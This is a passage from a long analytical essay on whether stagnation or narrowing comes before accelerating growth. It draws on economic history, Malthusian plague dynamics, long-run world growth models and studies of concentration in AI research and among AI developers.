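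Unrecorded investment in steam could hardly have depressed British growth in the meantime, because all the steam engines in Britain had a combined power of about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, less than a few hundred modern cars. The wider economy doesn't seem to have slowed either. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity grew faster after 1810 than before. Steam took a long time to matter, but it is a poor example of a technology causing a slump.

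### Computers and the slowdown after 2004

The idea of a productivity paradox arose from the spread of computers. American output per hour grew about 2.8% a year between the late 1940s and 1973, but only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades, even as companies bought more and more computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up from the mid-1990s and slowed again after 2004.

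Although this pattern resembles a J-curve, the unrecorded investment that accompanies software and hardware can't explain the weak growth that puzzled Solow in 1987. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that each dollar of software or hardware went with $10 of market value, and found that measured productivity began to diverge noticeably from the series corrected for this investment only in the 1990s.

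The understatement was largest in the late 1990s, when software investment was booming, and at its peak it lowered measured annual growth by about 1.6 percentage points. Measured productivity still grew unusually fast in those years, so the heavy unrecorded investment coincided with a boom rather than a slump.

The correction does not explain the slowdown after 2004 either. In the 2018 version of the study, it makes the slowdown larger.

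| Annual productivity growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 |
| Corrected for unrecorded capital | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 |

These figures assume that each dollar spent on computers came with the same amount of unrecorded investment throughout. If companies needed more reorganisation per dollar after 2004, the correction would explain some of the slowdown.

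Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reduced the correction. In their 2018 version, corrected productivity at the end of 2017 was 22% above the official level. In a revised version, the gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017, and the journal article by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) has the same 2017 figure. The revised gap adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004, which would explain just a quarter of the measured slowdown even if growth before then needed no correction. But much of the gap had already opened by 2004. If most of that earlier gap built up from the mid-1990s, as in the 2018 version, the corrected slowdown is still larger than the measured one.

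The slowdown extended beyond the United States. In a presentation also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reported slower productivity growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year between 1995 and 2004, but by 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021. A new technology could have slowed growth in so many countries, but so could the 2008 financial crisis or the fading of a one-off gain from the first wave of computers.

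### AI in American manufacturing

National figures mix companies that have adopted a technology with companies that have not, so McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve in individual factories. They helped the US Census Bureau write questions about AI for a compulsory 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, which had a 68% response rate. Managers reported whether their plants used AI for tasks such as quality control or maintenance, and whether they had technologies such as machine vision. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use.

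About 23% of plants used AI. With the number of workers, capital, other digital technology and management practices held constant, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. AI users also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people. These are signs of real disruption, and McElheran and colleagues conclude that the loss is not mainly a measurement error. Their J-curve therefore differs from the accounting version, in which a company may still be producing as much value as before.

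Comparing users with non-users may mislead if well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore used a survey question about whether the manager saw a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants that did not report this barrier used more AI. If the answer is otherwise unrelated to productivity, any difference in productivity between the two groups must come from their use of AI. On this assumption, the estimated productivity loss is about 44% for an increase of one standard deviation on the index.

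McElheran and colleagues do not apply that number to the average user. It covers only plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, and it leaves out those that would have adopted AI anyway, which are probably the best prepared for it. It also depends on the assumption that managers who are confident about AI expertise do not differ in some other way that affects productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed causal evidence of a J-curve in an earlier 2025 version, but the December 2025 version states that definitive causal estimates are not the aim.

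Older plants had the largest losses. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets. But within companies that used AI, plants that had not adopted it had about 40% higher labour productivity, according to the same kind of estimate as the 44% loss. If that is right, the loss at one plant may overstate the loss to the company.

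The evidence for the rising part of the J comes from separate data. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher in AI use had about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Heavier use was also associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. Both results cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. The data also don't include the year each plant adopted AI or track a single group of plants through both the fall and the rise. There is fairly good evidence of an early loss, but weaker evidence that the same plants later do better.

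McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict its use of AI. This makes it less likely that the early productivity loss appears only because struggling plants turned to AI.

The survey predates the spread of chatbots and other generative AI, so it covers mainly systems that predict or recognise things. For the newer tools, EIG, a think tank, compared how widely companies in each sector had adopted AI by 2025 with the change in that sector's productivity growth, and found mixed results. These results are compatible with a J-curve, but also with AI having had little effect so far.

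### Whether a J-curve can be wrong

The main objection is that a believer in the J-curve can explain both disappointing productivity, by saying that companies are still investing, and rising productivity, by saying that the investment has paid off. Almost any delay is consistent with the historical examples, which range from a generation for electricity to half a century or more for steam. Slowdowns also usually have other possible causes. The one in the 1970s, for example, began around the time of the 1973 oil crisis.

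Defenders can reply that, besides bad years followed by good ones, the J-curve requires a large and growing investment in things like training and new procedures, which researchers can look for while productivity is still low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology that does not generate such investment should not count as general-purpose.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for AI. American growth was 0.55 percentage points a year lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007. Unrecorded investment would have had to total $107 billion in 2017 to account for that difference. Companies worldwide were spending an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion on AI, so each recorded dollar would have needed about $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment. They thought this possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when companies had spent much less on AI, so the theory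 can't be used to explain every low growth figure.

Tests of this explanation rely on share prices, which reflect unrecorded skills and procedures but also monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm. During the boom in technology shares of the late 1990s, an overpriced company would have looked like one with a lot of hidden capital. The multiplier for computers is also imprecise. The $10 figure comes from an earlier estimate of about $12, which had a standard error of $4, so anything from about $4 to $20 is consistent with the data.

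The forecast would be much stricter if it named a deadline and the level productivity should reach by then. Computer hardware is an example of what the later stage can look like. Investment in it slowed after the dot-com boom, and measured growth became too high, as expected, but only by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016.

### Engels' pause

British wages during the Industrial Revolution are another common example of a difficult period before prosperity. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12%. Robert Allen published this comparison in 2009 and called the period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845.

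Allen argues that the gains went to the owners of capital. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which was scarce because most saving came out of profits. Both the rate of profit and the share of national income going to profits rose. Owners reinvested much of the money, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

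Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute stagnant wages to rapid population growth, which in their model pushes wages down unless productivity rises fast enough to compensate. Wages could then stagnate even if capital owners' share of income did not rise.

The two explanations account for somewhat different facts. In the simplest model used by Bouscasse and colleagues, wages are a fixed fraction of output per worker, so population growth holds back both equally. Population growth can therefore explain why output per worker grew slowly, but not why wages grew even more slowly. Allen's explanation concerns a fall in labour's share of income. If his two figures are comparable, that share must have fallen by almost a quarter, for example from 60% to 46%.

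The disagreement is also partly about the facts to be explained. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage index, which rises little before 1840. Bouscasse and colleagues use Gregory Clark's wage series, in which wages stagnate during the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. In Clark's series, the pause comes earlier and less of it needs to be explained by profits.

In both versions of Engels' pause, wages plateaued while the economy grew faster than it had before. Output per worker grew by about 0.6% a year between 1780 and 1840, and England's population roughly doubled, so total output must have nearly tripled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention Engels' pause as a forerunner of the productivity J-curve, but stagnant wages are not evidence of low measured productivity.

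### Plateaus in the performance of technologies

A technology's performance can also stagnate, regardless of the economy. Korzekwa's survey has the most direct evidence on whether such plateaus come before major advances. In most of his cases, the famous advance did not follow a plateau. Any long stagnation came before earlier, lesser-known advances, and progress was already rapid by the time of the famous one.

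The laser shows both parts of the pattern. For centuries before about 1800, people made almost no progress in producing more intense light. Progress was then fairly slow until the 1930s, when electric discharge lamps appeared. The argon flash, which uses an explosion to produce a brief burst of light, followed in the early 1940s. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, after several decades of notable improvements, so only the earlier improvements directly followed the stagnation.

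Progress also became much faster after the laser. The highest available light intensity doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, or 7% a year. After 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years, which multiplied it by about a billion.

Telecommunications sped up less dramatically. Korzekwa measures their performance by multiplying bandwidth, the amount of information a line carries per second, by the distance it covers. This product doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards, so growth rose from about 12% to 41% a year. He is unsure how to interpret the change, because a curve with a smoothly rising growth rate also fits the whole record of more than 150 years. If that curve is right, fibre optics may have continued an acceleration that was already under way.

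New methods often perform poorly at first, similar to the dip that McElheran and colleagues found in factories. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed after three weeks, and the first laser was too dim for its spot to show up in a photograph. Records of the best available performance don't show these dips, because people can keep using the old method until the new one overtakes it. Manufacturers who have already rebuilt their production lines can't keep using the old method.

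Korzekwa suggests that progress speeds up after an invention because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Inventors concentrate on getting a device to work at all, and once it does, they and others can learn from using it. This can happen without a plateau beforehand. But he thinks the difficulty of making arc lamps brighter may have helped bring about the argon flash, since nobody would have needed to use explosions for light if arc lamps could have been improved enough.

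He drew most of his sample from suspected sudden jumps, so technologies that stagnated and never recovered were unlikely to be included. That makes it impossible to say how often stagnation leads to an advance. He also considers the pattern of rapid progress before an advance less reliable than the pattern of rapid progress after one.

Computer hardware, one of the most important technologies of the century, is the clearest exception to faster progress afterwards. Korzekwa points to Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, and to related trends in computing. These trends stayed smooth as engineers changed the underlying technology, rather than speeding up with each new method.

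## Population collapse and the long-run growth of the world economy

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population grows whenever ordinary people earn more than they need to live on, and that this growth eventually brings their earnings back down. In his theory, a plague that shrinks the population raises the survivors' earnings, and the population then grows until earnings fall again.

### Fewer people on the same land

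After a plague, the survivors have more land each. They can abandon the poorest fields and keep more animals, so each worker produces more and employers have to pay more. Better-fed families then raise more children, the population recovers, and pay falls again as people return to the poor fields.

The table shows how this might happen in an imaginary country where halving the population raises output per person by 41% and technology never changes.

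| | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the plague | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Just after | 50 | 141 | 71 |
| 150 years later | 71 | 119 | 84 |
| 300 years later | 84 | 109 | 92 |
| 450 years later | 92 | 104 | 96 |

On its own, the Malthusian mechanism predicts that output per person jumps once after the plague and then declines slowly for centuries as the population recovers, which is close to the opposite of an acceleration. Total output grows after the plague, but only by about 0.1% a year at first and then ever more slowly, and it never rises above its old level.

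Population recovers from a plague so slowly that people can mistake the higher income for a permanent improvement. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes in pre-industrial England raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. At that pace, half of a plague's effect on population takes more than a century to fade. Two earlier estimates of this half-life are 107 and 431 years. English workers were still well paid a century after the Black Death, but by 1630 wages and population had both returned to their 1300 levels.

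Some economists doubt that losing people raises incomes even temporarily. In the tradition of Adam Smith, growth comes from specialisation, and specialists need customers. If a district's population falls from 10,000 to 5,000, it may no longer have enough work to keep a dyer busy all year, and people would then have to dye their own cloth, with worse results.

The Black Death is a good test, since it killed about 40% of Europeans but left fields, tools and buildings intact. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, review the aftermath in England, northern Italy and Spain, which have the best records. At first the plague mainly caused chaos. Crops rotted in the fields, and English real wages fell by about 20% in two years. Over the following half-century, wages and output per person rose by similar amounts in northern Italy, as Malthus would have expected.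 In England output per person rose much less than wages did. In Spain both fell until the end of the century, perhaps because Spain already had too few people for its land before the plague.

The gap between wages and output in England may reflect lost trade, as the followers of Smith would predict, but people also seem to have worked less. The historian Ian Blanchard estimated that peasants worked 264 days a year before the plague and 200 to 210 afterwards. John Hatcher, another historian, doubts that they chose all of this leisure, because regular work at the high recorded wages was hard to find. Either way, daily wages overstate how much a labourer's yearly income rose.

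The possible gain also depends on how much of a country's income comes from land and other natural resources. Under a formula that Jedwab and colleagues take from the economists David Weil and Joshua Wilde, the death of 40% of the population raises income per person by about half only if that share is around 75%. If the share is 30%, as is typical in poor countries today, the gain is about 18%.

### How a plague might raise incomes permanently

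Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argued in 2013 that the Black Death permanently raised incomes in north-western Europe by changing death and birth rates.

Survivors who could afford more than food bought cloth, metalware and other goods made in towns, so the towns grew. European towns were filthy, and people died younger there than in the countryside. As Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama summarise the argument in an earlier working paper, the move to the towns held back population growth and so kept incomes high. Rulers could also tax a richer population more heavily, and they spent much of the money on war. Armies spread disease, which kept the population down further.

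A made-up example can show why a large plague might have a lasting effect when a small one would not. In this example, the birth rate rises steadily with income, while the death rate jumps by 6 per thousand once income passes 130, because of crowded towns and more frequent wars.

| Income per person | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | What happens next |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 36 | 36 | Nothing changes |
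| 110 | 37 | 36 | Population grows, income falls |
| 140 | 40 | 42 | Population shrinks, income rises |
| 160 | 42 | 42 | Nothing changes |
| 180 | 44 | 42 | Population grows, income falls |

If a plague raises income from 100 to 110, the population recovers and income returns to 100. If the plague raises income to 140, deaths exceed births, and the population keeps shrinking until income reaches 160 and stays there.

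Voigtländer and Voth also argue that population collapse led English women to marry later. With fewer people to feed, landowners turned grain fields into pasture, and livestock farming employed more women. Many of these women worked as live-in servants, who had to stay single, so they married later and had fewer children. The dry summers of southern Europe suited livestock less well, which would explain why women there continued to marry young. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this account, arguing that married women could do the same farm work, so pasture gave nobody a special reason to delay marriage.

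Even if both arguments are right, they explain a higher level of income but not faster growth. In the table, income rises from 100 to 160 and then stops rising. Explaining lasting growth requires a further step, such as people in larger towns inventing more. That is plausible, but the effect would have been slow, since Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England until two and a half centuries after the plague.

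### Plagues without a take-off

The places that lost the most people to the plague did not consistently do best later, as they should have if losing people led to faster growth. According to Jedwab and colleagues, the plague killed about 55% of the population in England and about half in Italy, but only 20% to 35% in the Low Countries. Yet from 1500 the Netherlands and England caught up with northern Italy and eventually overtook it.

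Northern Italy behaved much as Malthus would have predicted. It was the richest part of Europe before the Black Death. Its wages and incomes rose afterwards, then fell from the sixteenth century, when the population began to recover, until the nineteenth. Another severe plague struck in 1630, and the historian Guido Alfani has argued that it contributed to Italy's decline by killing many skilled workers in the towns. Anyone who credits the Black Death with starting growth in Europe has to explain why this later plague seems to have harmed Italy's economy.

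Scarce labour had different political results in western and eastern Europe. Western landlords competed for workers and gradually gave up serfdom, and Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that changes of this kind were critical to the rise of western Europe. Eastern landlords tied peasants to the land instead. Scarcity gives workers more bargaining power, but it also gives landlords more reason to use force, so the death toll alone does not determine which side wins. The comparison is imperfect, because eastern cities seem to have suffered less from the plague, and the harshest forms of eastern serfdom developed more than a century later.

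Egypt also lost a large but unknown share of its population. Its farms depended on dykes and canals that needed constant repair. Stuart Borsch argued in 2005 that too few villagers survived to maintain them, while the soldiers who controlled the land demanded more from those who remained, so farm output collapsed. The economic historians Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller are less pessimistic and find that the plague raised Egyptian wages for a time, but lasting growth did not follow on either account.

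The comparison between cities is cleaner, because chance largely determined how badly each one suffered. About 80% of people died in Trento but only 45% in nearby Verona, and a city's mortality had no clear connection with its size or trade. In a sample of 165 cities, Jedwab and colleagues found that a city that lost 10% of its people was still 8.7% smaller in 1400. By 1500 the average city had regained its old population, and mortality no longer made a difference to city size. The worst-affected cities show no sign of having gained an advantage. Europe as a whole may still have benefited, because city size is not the same as income and migrants from less affected areas did much of the refilling.

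A defender of the argument could say that the plague led to growth only where farming, marriage customs and politics were favourable, which may well be true of north-western Europe. But each added condition makes the plague itself less useful to a forecaster, who would also need to know whether that condition held.

### Golden ages that ended

Growth has also started in many places and then stopped. In 2002 the historian Jack Goldstone called these periods efflorescences, sharp and often unexpected upturns in population and prosperity that may last for generations. His examples include the Dutch golden age and eighteenth-century China. In his view, pre-industrial economies were often capable of growth, and the question to answer about the Industrial Revolution is why growth continued.

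Some efflorescences did follow a population collapse. War, famine and disease killed many millions of people in China as the Ming dynasty fell in the mid-seventeenth century. Under the Qing emperors who followed, farmers settled new land and planted American crops, and the population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century. By the mid-nineteenth century, rebellions were devastating the country. Pamuk and Shatzmiller likewise suggest that the plague of Justinian, which began in the sixth century, raised wages in the Middle East and so contributed to the golden age of Islam.

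The Dutch golden age had no comparable collapse shortly before it. A country that has lost much of its population may be more likely to flourish, but historians choose these cases because they flourished, and nobody seems to have counted the collapses that led only to poverty. Growth also faded in the cases that support the idea.

Nobody living through the first century of a boom could tell from wages alone whether it was an efflorescence or the start of lasting growth. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that population responds so slowly to income that a few centuries of modest productivity growth can keep wages several times higher than at other times. When productivity stops growing, wages fall again over several more centuries.

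### Cold weather and the first farmers

Historians most often credit the Industrial Revolution and the start of farming with speeding up growth, and some archaeologists think that hardship came before farming. About 12,900 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, much of the northern hemisphere turned cold again for around 1,200 years, a period geologists call the Younger Dryas.

In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, the people archaeologists call the Natufians had been living in hamlets on gazelle and wild plants, including cereals. From the late 1980s, Ofer Bar-Yosef and other archaeologists developed the hypothesis that the cold reduced the supply of wild cereals and that people began to sow them to make up for the loss. If so, a bottleneck in food led to a new way of producing it, and the population may also have fallen.

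The most direct evidence came from Abu Hureyra in Syria. In 2001 Gordon Hillman and colleagues reported a few rye grains from the Younger Dryas that looked domesticated, along with the seeds of weeds that grow in tilled soil. Sue Colledge and James Conolly reassessed the plant remains in 2010 and concluded that people there could simply have been gathering a wider range of wild plants. Clearer signs of cultivation in the region date from after the cold ended about 11,700 years ago, and domesticated cereals became common at least a thousand years later.

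This sequence fits the idea that people started experimenting in the cold and succeeded once it was warmer, but it fits the opposite explanation at least as well. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was practically impossible during the ice age because the climate was dry and changeable and the air contained too little carbon dioxide for plants to grow well. On this view, the warm, stable climate that followed made farming possible, and the Younger Dryas only delayed it.

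The Younger Dryas explanation for farming has other difficulties. Chemical evidence from gazelle teeth, published in 2016, suggests that the southern Levant became cooler but not drier. Some Natufians responded to the cold by leaving their hamlets and moving around more, which is an unlikely first step towards farming. Earlier and longer cold periods had not led people to farm. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America also took up farming independently, in some places only about 5,000 years ago, so the Younger Dryas cannot have pushed all of them into it.

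Farming may not have made populations grow faster everywhere. In 2016 Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a guide to population. They estimated that the hunter-gatherer population in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year, roughly the same rate as that of early European farmers.

### One curve for the whole of history

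Some economists have looked for a pattern in the entire record of world output, rather than studying a single plague or cold spell. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so economists estimate earlier output mainly by multiplying population by a subsistence income.

*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output took. Output doubled over the first thousand years AD and again by around 1570. The next doublings took about 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and those since 1975 have taken 20 years or more. The doubling that ended around 1570 was much quicker than the one before, even though it included the Black Death. The only plateau before a further speed-up was the pair of 40-year doublings between 1860 and 1940.

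In 1993, Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration by assuming that everyone has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, which everyone else can then use. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Under Malthusian conditions, better technology soon leads to more people instead of higher incomes, so the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

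Kremer supported the idea by comparing places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the ice age. By about 1500, the large landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out. The model predicts this order, although these places differ in much more than size.

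In Kremer's model, population loss slows growth because fewer people produce fewer new ideas. A plague leaves existing knowledge intact, so the population can recover, but if half the population is missing for a century, the world loses about half a century's worth of inventions. This contradicts the view that a population collapse makes faster growth come sooner, at least for the world as a whole.

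The economist Robin Hanson instead divided history into a few growth modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a roughly constant pace. The table gives the doubling times from the 2000 revision of Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
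| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks strange because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His formula lets one mode replace another gradually, and in it the change from farming to industry is still incomplete. He also tried adding several exponential curves together. That gives industry a more familiar doubling time of 15 years, starting in 1903, but it needs an extra mode from 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret.

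A sum of growing exponentials cannot contain a slump. Its growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by size, and it rises over time because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose an old sector of 1,000 units grows by 0.1% a year and a new sector of 1 unit grows by 2%. Total growth is 0.10% at the start, 0.18% after 200 years, 0.54% after 300 and 1.37% after 400. Growth accelerates without either sector shrinking first. Hanson's gradual version has the same property, so real slumps appear only as errors in the fit. Most of his errors seem to come from ups and downs lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

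The evidence behind Hanson's earliest figures includes a population bottleneck. He took his estimate of about 10,000 humans two million years ago from a genetic study of such bottlenecks. His series begins at that point, so it has no earlier growth rate to compare with the later one. For the time before, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years but is a different kind of measure.

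David Roodman returned to a single curve and added chance to it. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts in 10,000 BCE with an output of $1.6 billion, or 4 million people at $400 each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In words, his equation is:

growth rate = a constant × output raised to a power, plus random shocks

If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, a power of 0 gives exponential growth. With a power of 1, the growth rate is proportional to output itself, as it is to population in Kremer's model. Roodman estimates the power at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

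The shocks include downturns that Roodman compares to the Black Death. In his model, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so a plague that cut world output by 40% would reduce the expected growth rate by about a quarter. The timing of takeoff depends heavily on chance. Among twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one takes off by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE.

Roodman's curve, extended forward from 2019, reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He does not believe output can become infinite, and he interprets the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he adds depletable natural resources to a related model, the explosive growth turns into a crash.

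Roodman's model underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution. When he fits it only to figures up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeats the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the earlier figures to the fit, and output is above the 90th percentile both times. Three underestimates in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

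One of Roodman's simulations shows a fall in population, then centuries of near-stagnation, then explosive growth. It uses a more detailed model in which people can invest in technology, skills and equipment. But the population falls at first only because he started with more people than the simulated economy could feed. The later acceleration comes from investment in technology and would not happen if technology stood still.

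### How far to trust the ancient figures

All these curves depend on figures that may be little better than guesses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined their sources and found very little evidence of hyperbolic growth before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition at that time would explain the evidence at least as well as an acceleration under way since the Stone Age.

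A fairly small error in a population estimate can remove an apparent acceleration in growth. A widely used atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rose from about 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead fell from about 0.042% to 0.034%. An error of that size is plausible, because nobody counted most of the world's people in AD 1.

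The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 might be this bad. But he thought that discarding them should mostly return us to our earlier beliefs, and that steady acceleration with some noise was a simpler idea than two sudden jumps. Hanson's version has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better whether or not it is true. Christiano also thought it fit poorly after 1500, where the data are relatively good.

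Garfinkel replied that a transition spreading unevenly from country to country would also look gradual in world totals. He gave some weight to the many ways industrial societies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, schools and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within a few centuries, and that one change may have set off others.

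Roodman argued in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the power in the equation was 1, when any power above 0 produces acceleration. Garfinkel did test for a power above 0 using population figures up to 1700, and found a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both constant growth and fairly strong acceleration. Roodman also questioned how to judge the fit, pointing out that any curve fits if one doesn't specify how large and how independent its errors may be. He still thought it quite plausible that growth had sped up in separate episodes.

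Hanson's modes also have a theoretical weakness. Roodman observes that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every later economic revolution already existed at the start of the series. Kremer's model does explain where the acceleration comes from, but Garfinkel thinks it exaggerates how much early growth came from invention, as opposed to clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to Garfinkel, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the last five hundred years, but it seems to overstate the fit for earlier periods.

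Garfinkel also mentions a fairly common account in which growth slowed during the hunting era, and again during the farming era, until a breakthrough let it surge. This is the only pattern in the debate with a narrow phase before each acceleration. To test it, we would need to know whether growth was falling just before people began to farm, and Christiano doubts that we can learn anything about growth from figures for such remote times. Records from before the Industrial Revolution are much better, at least for England, where productivity growth had risen two centuries earlier.

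## Whether AI has narrowed, and when its progress sped up

AI has not had an equivalent of a population collapse, as the numbers of researchers, papers and systems have grown quickly for more than a decade. The other kinds of narrowing might apply. Researchers may have settled on fewer methods, a few companies may have pulled ahead, or chips and electricity may have become scarce. AI has also been through two slumps, when governments and companies stopped funding much of the work.

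### Research topics

AI researchers have tried very different ways of making machines act intelligently. In the 1950s they mostly wrote logical rules, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, programs that applied rules of thumb from human specialists. Since about 2012 they have focused mostly on deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn patterns from data.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether the success of deep learning had narrowed AI research. They downloaded the 1.84 million articles posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out the roughly 100,000 about AI. They then used software to group words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, which gave 557 usable topics.

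Some of their measures of diversity resemble those that Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter used for aircraft. Another, the Rao–Stirling index, combines how evenly the research is spread with how different the topics are:

diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of share × share × distance

Suppose a field has two topics, and the distance between them is 1. If each accounts for half of the research, the index is 0.25. If one grows to 90% of the research, the index falls to 0.09, even though both topics still exist. If they instead keep equal shares but become more similar, reducing the distance to 0.2, the index falls to 0.05.

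On this index, and on measures of evenness alone, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure, which ignores how much research each topic attracts, mostly levelled off too, but not at the same time. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another method of finding topics, and equal numbers of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and stagnation, and in some cases a decline.

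The main result is therefore that AI research stopped broadening, which is a weaker finding than narrowing. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that narrowing comes before growth. About 94% of the AI papers date from after 2012, so the boom in research began while its topics were becoming more diverse.

Companies had narrower interests than universities. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each group, and the papers involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also seemed narrow for their size, although these estimates are very uncertain.

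A later essay, the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, acknowledges that concentrating on one approach might make research more efficient, because fewer people would waste time on dead ends. The claim depends on this mechanism, but the study did not measure it. The essay suggests that losing alternatives probably does more harm than good, but says this needs more evidence.

Later studies mostly find more concentration. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked paper topics at five AI conferences and journals from 2017 to 2025 and found that their ranking changed abruptly after 2022. At one venue for language research, papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation with neural networks, once the leading topic, had peaked around 2019. Older specialised topics lost share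 as the venue grew, although their number of papers did not fall.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the terms used in pairs of papers. The average difference between papers fell almost in a straight line in computer science but hardly changed in physics and mathematics. The steady decline suggests that computer science papers were already converging before language models became popular, and that the convergence did not speed up much afterwards. The result covers all of computer science, so part of the decline may come from computer scientists in other areas taking up AI rather than from AI itself narrowing.

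*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which sorted AI papers into 150 topics, also suggests that deep learning has overshadowed other work. But *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift in popular topics between 2020 and 2025, from larger models and basic perception towards safety, AI agents and systems that combine text with images. Researchers may therefore have converged on one kind of model while using it for a wider range of purposes.

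### Companies near the frontier

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table of these scores through December 2025, which can be used to count how many developers had a model scoring close to the best.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set every record since March 2022, so the group at the top has been small for years. The group just behind it has grown slightly. At the end of 2023, five developers had a model within ten points of the best score, and at the end of 2025 there were seven: the three record holders, xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. A ten-point gap also meant a shorter lag by then, because the best score took about eight months to rise ten points, down from more than a year in the earlier period.

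Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. If these open-weight models fell further behind closed ones, whose weights are not published, fewer organisations would have access to the best technology. The table below shows the lag between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching a similar one.

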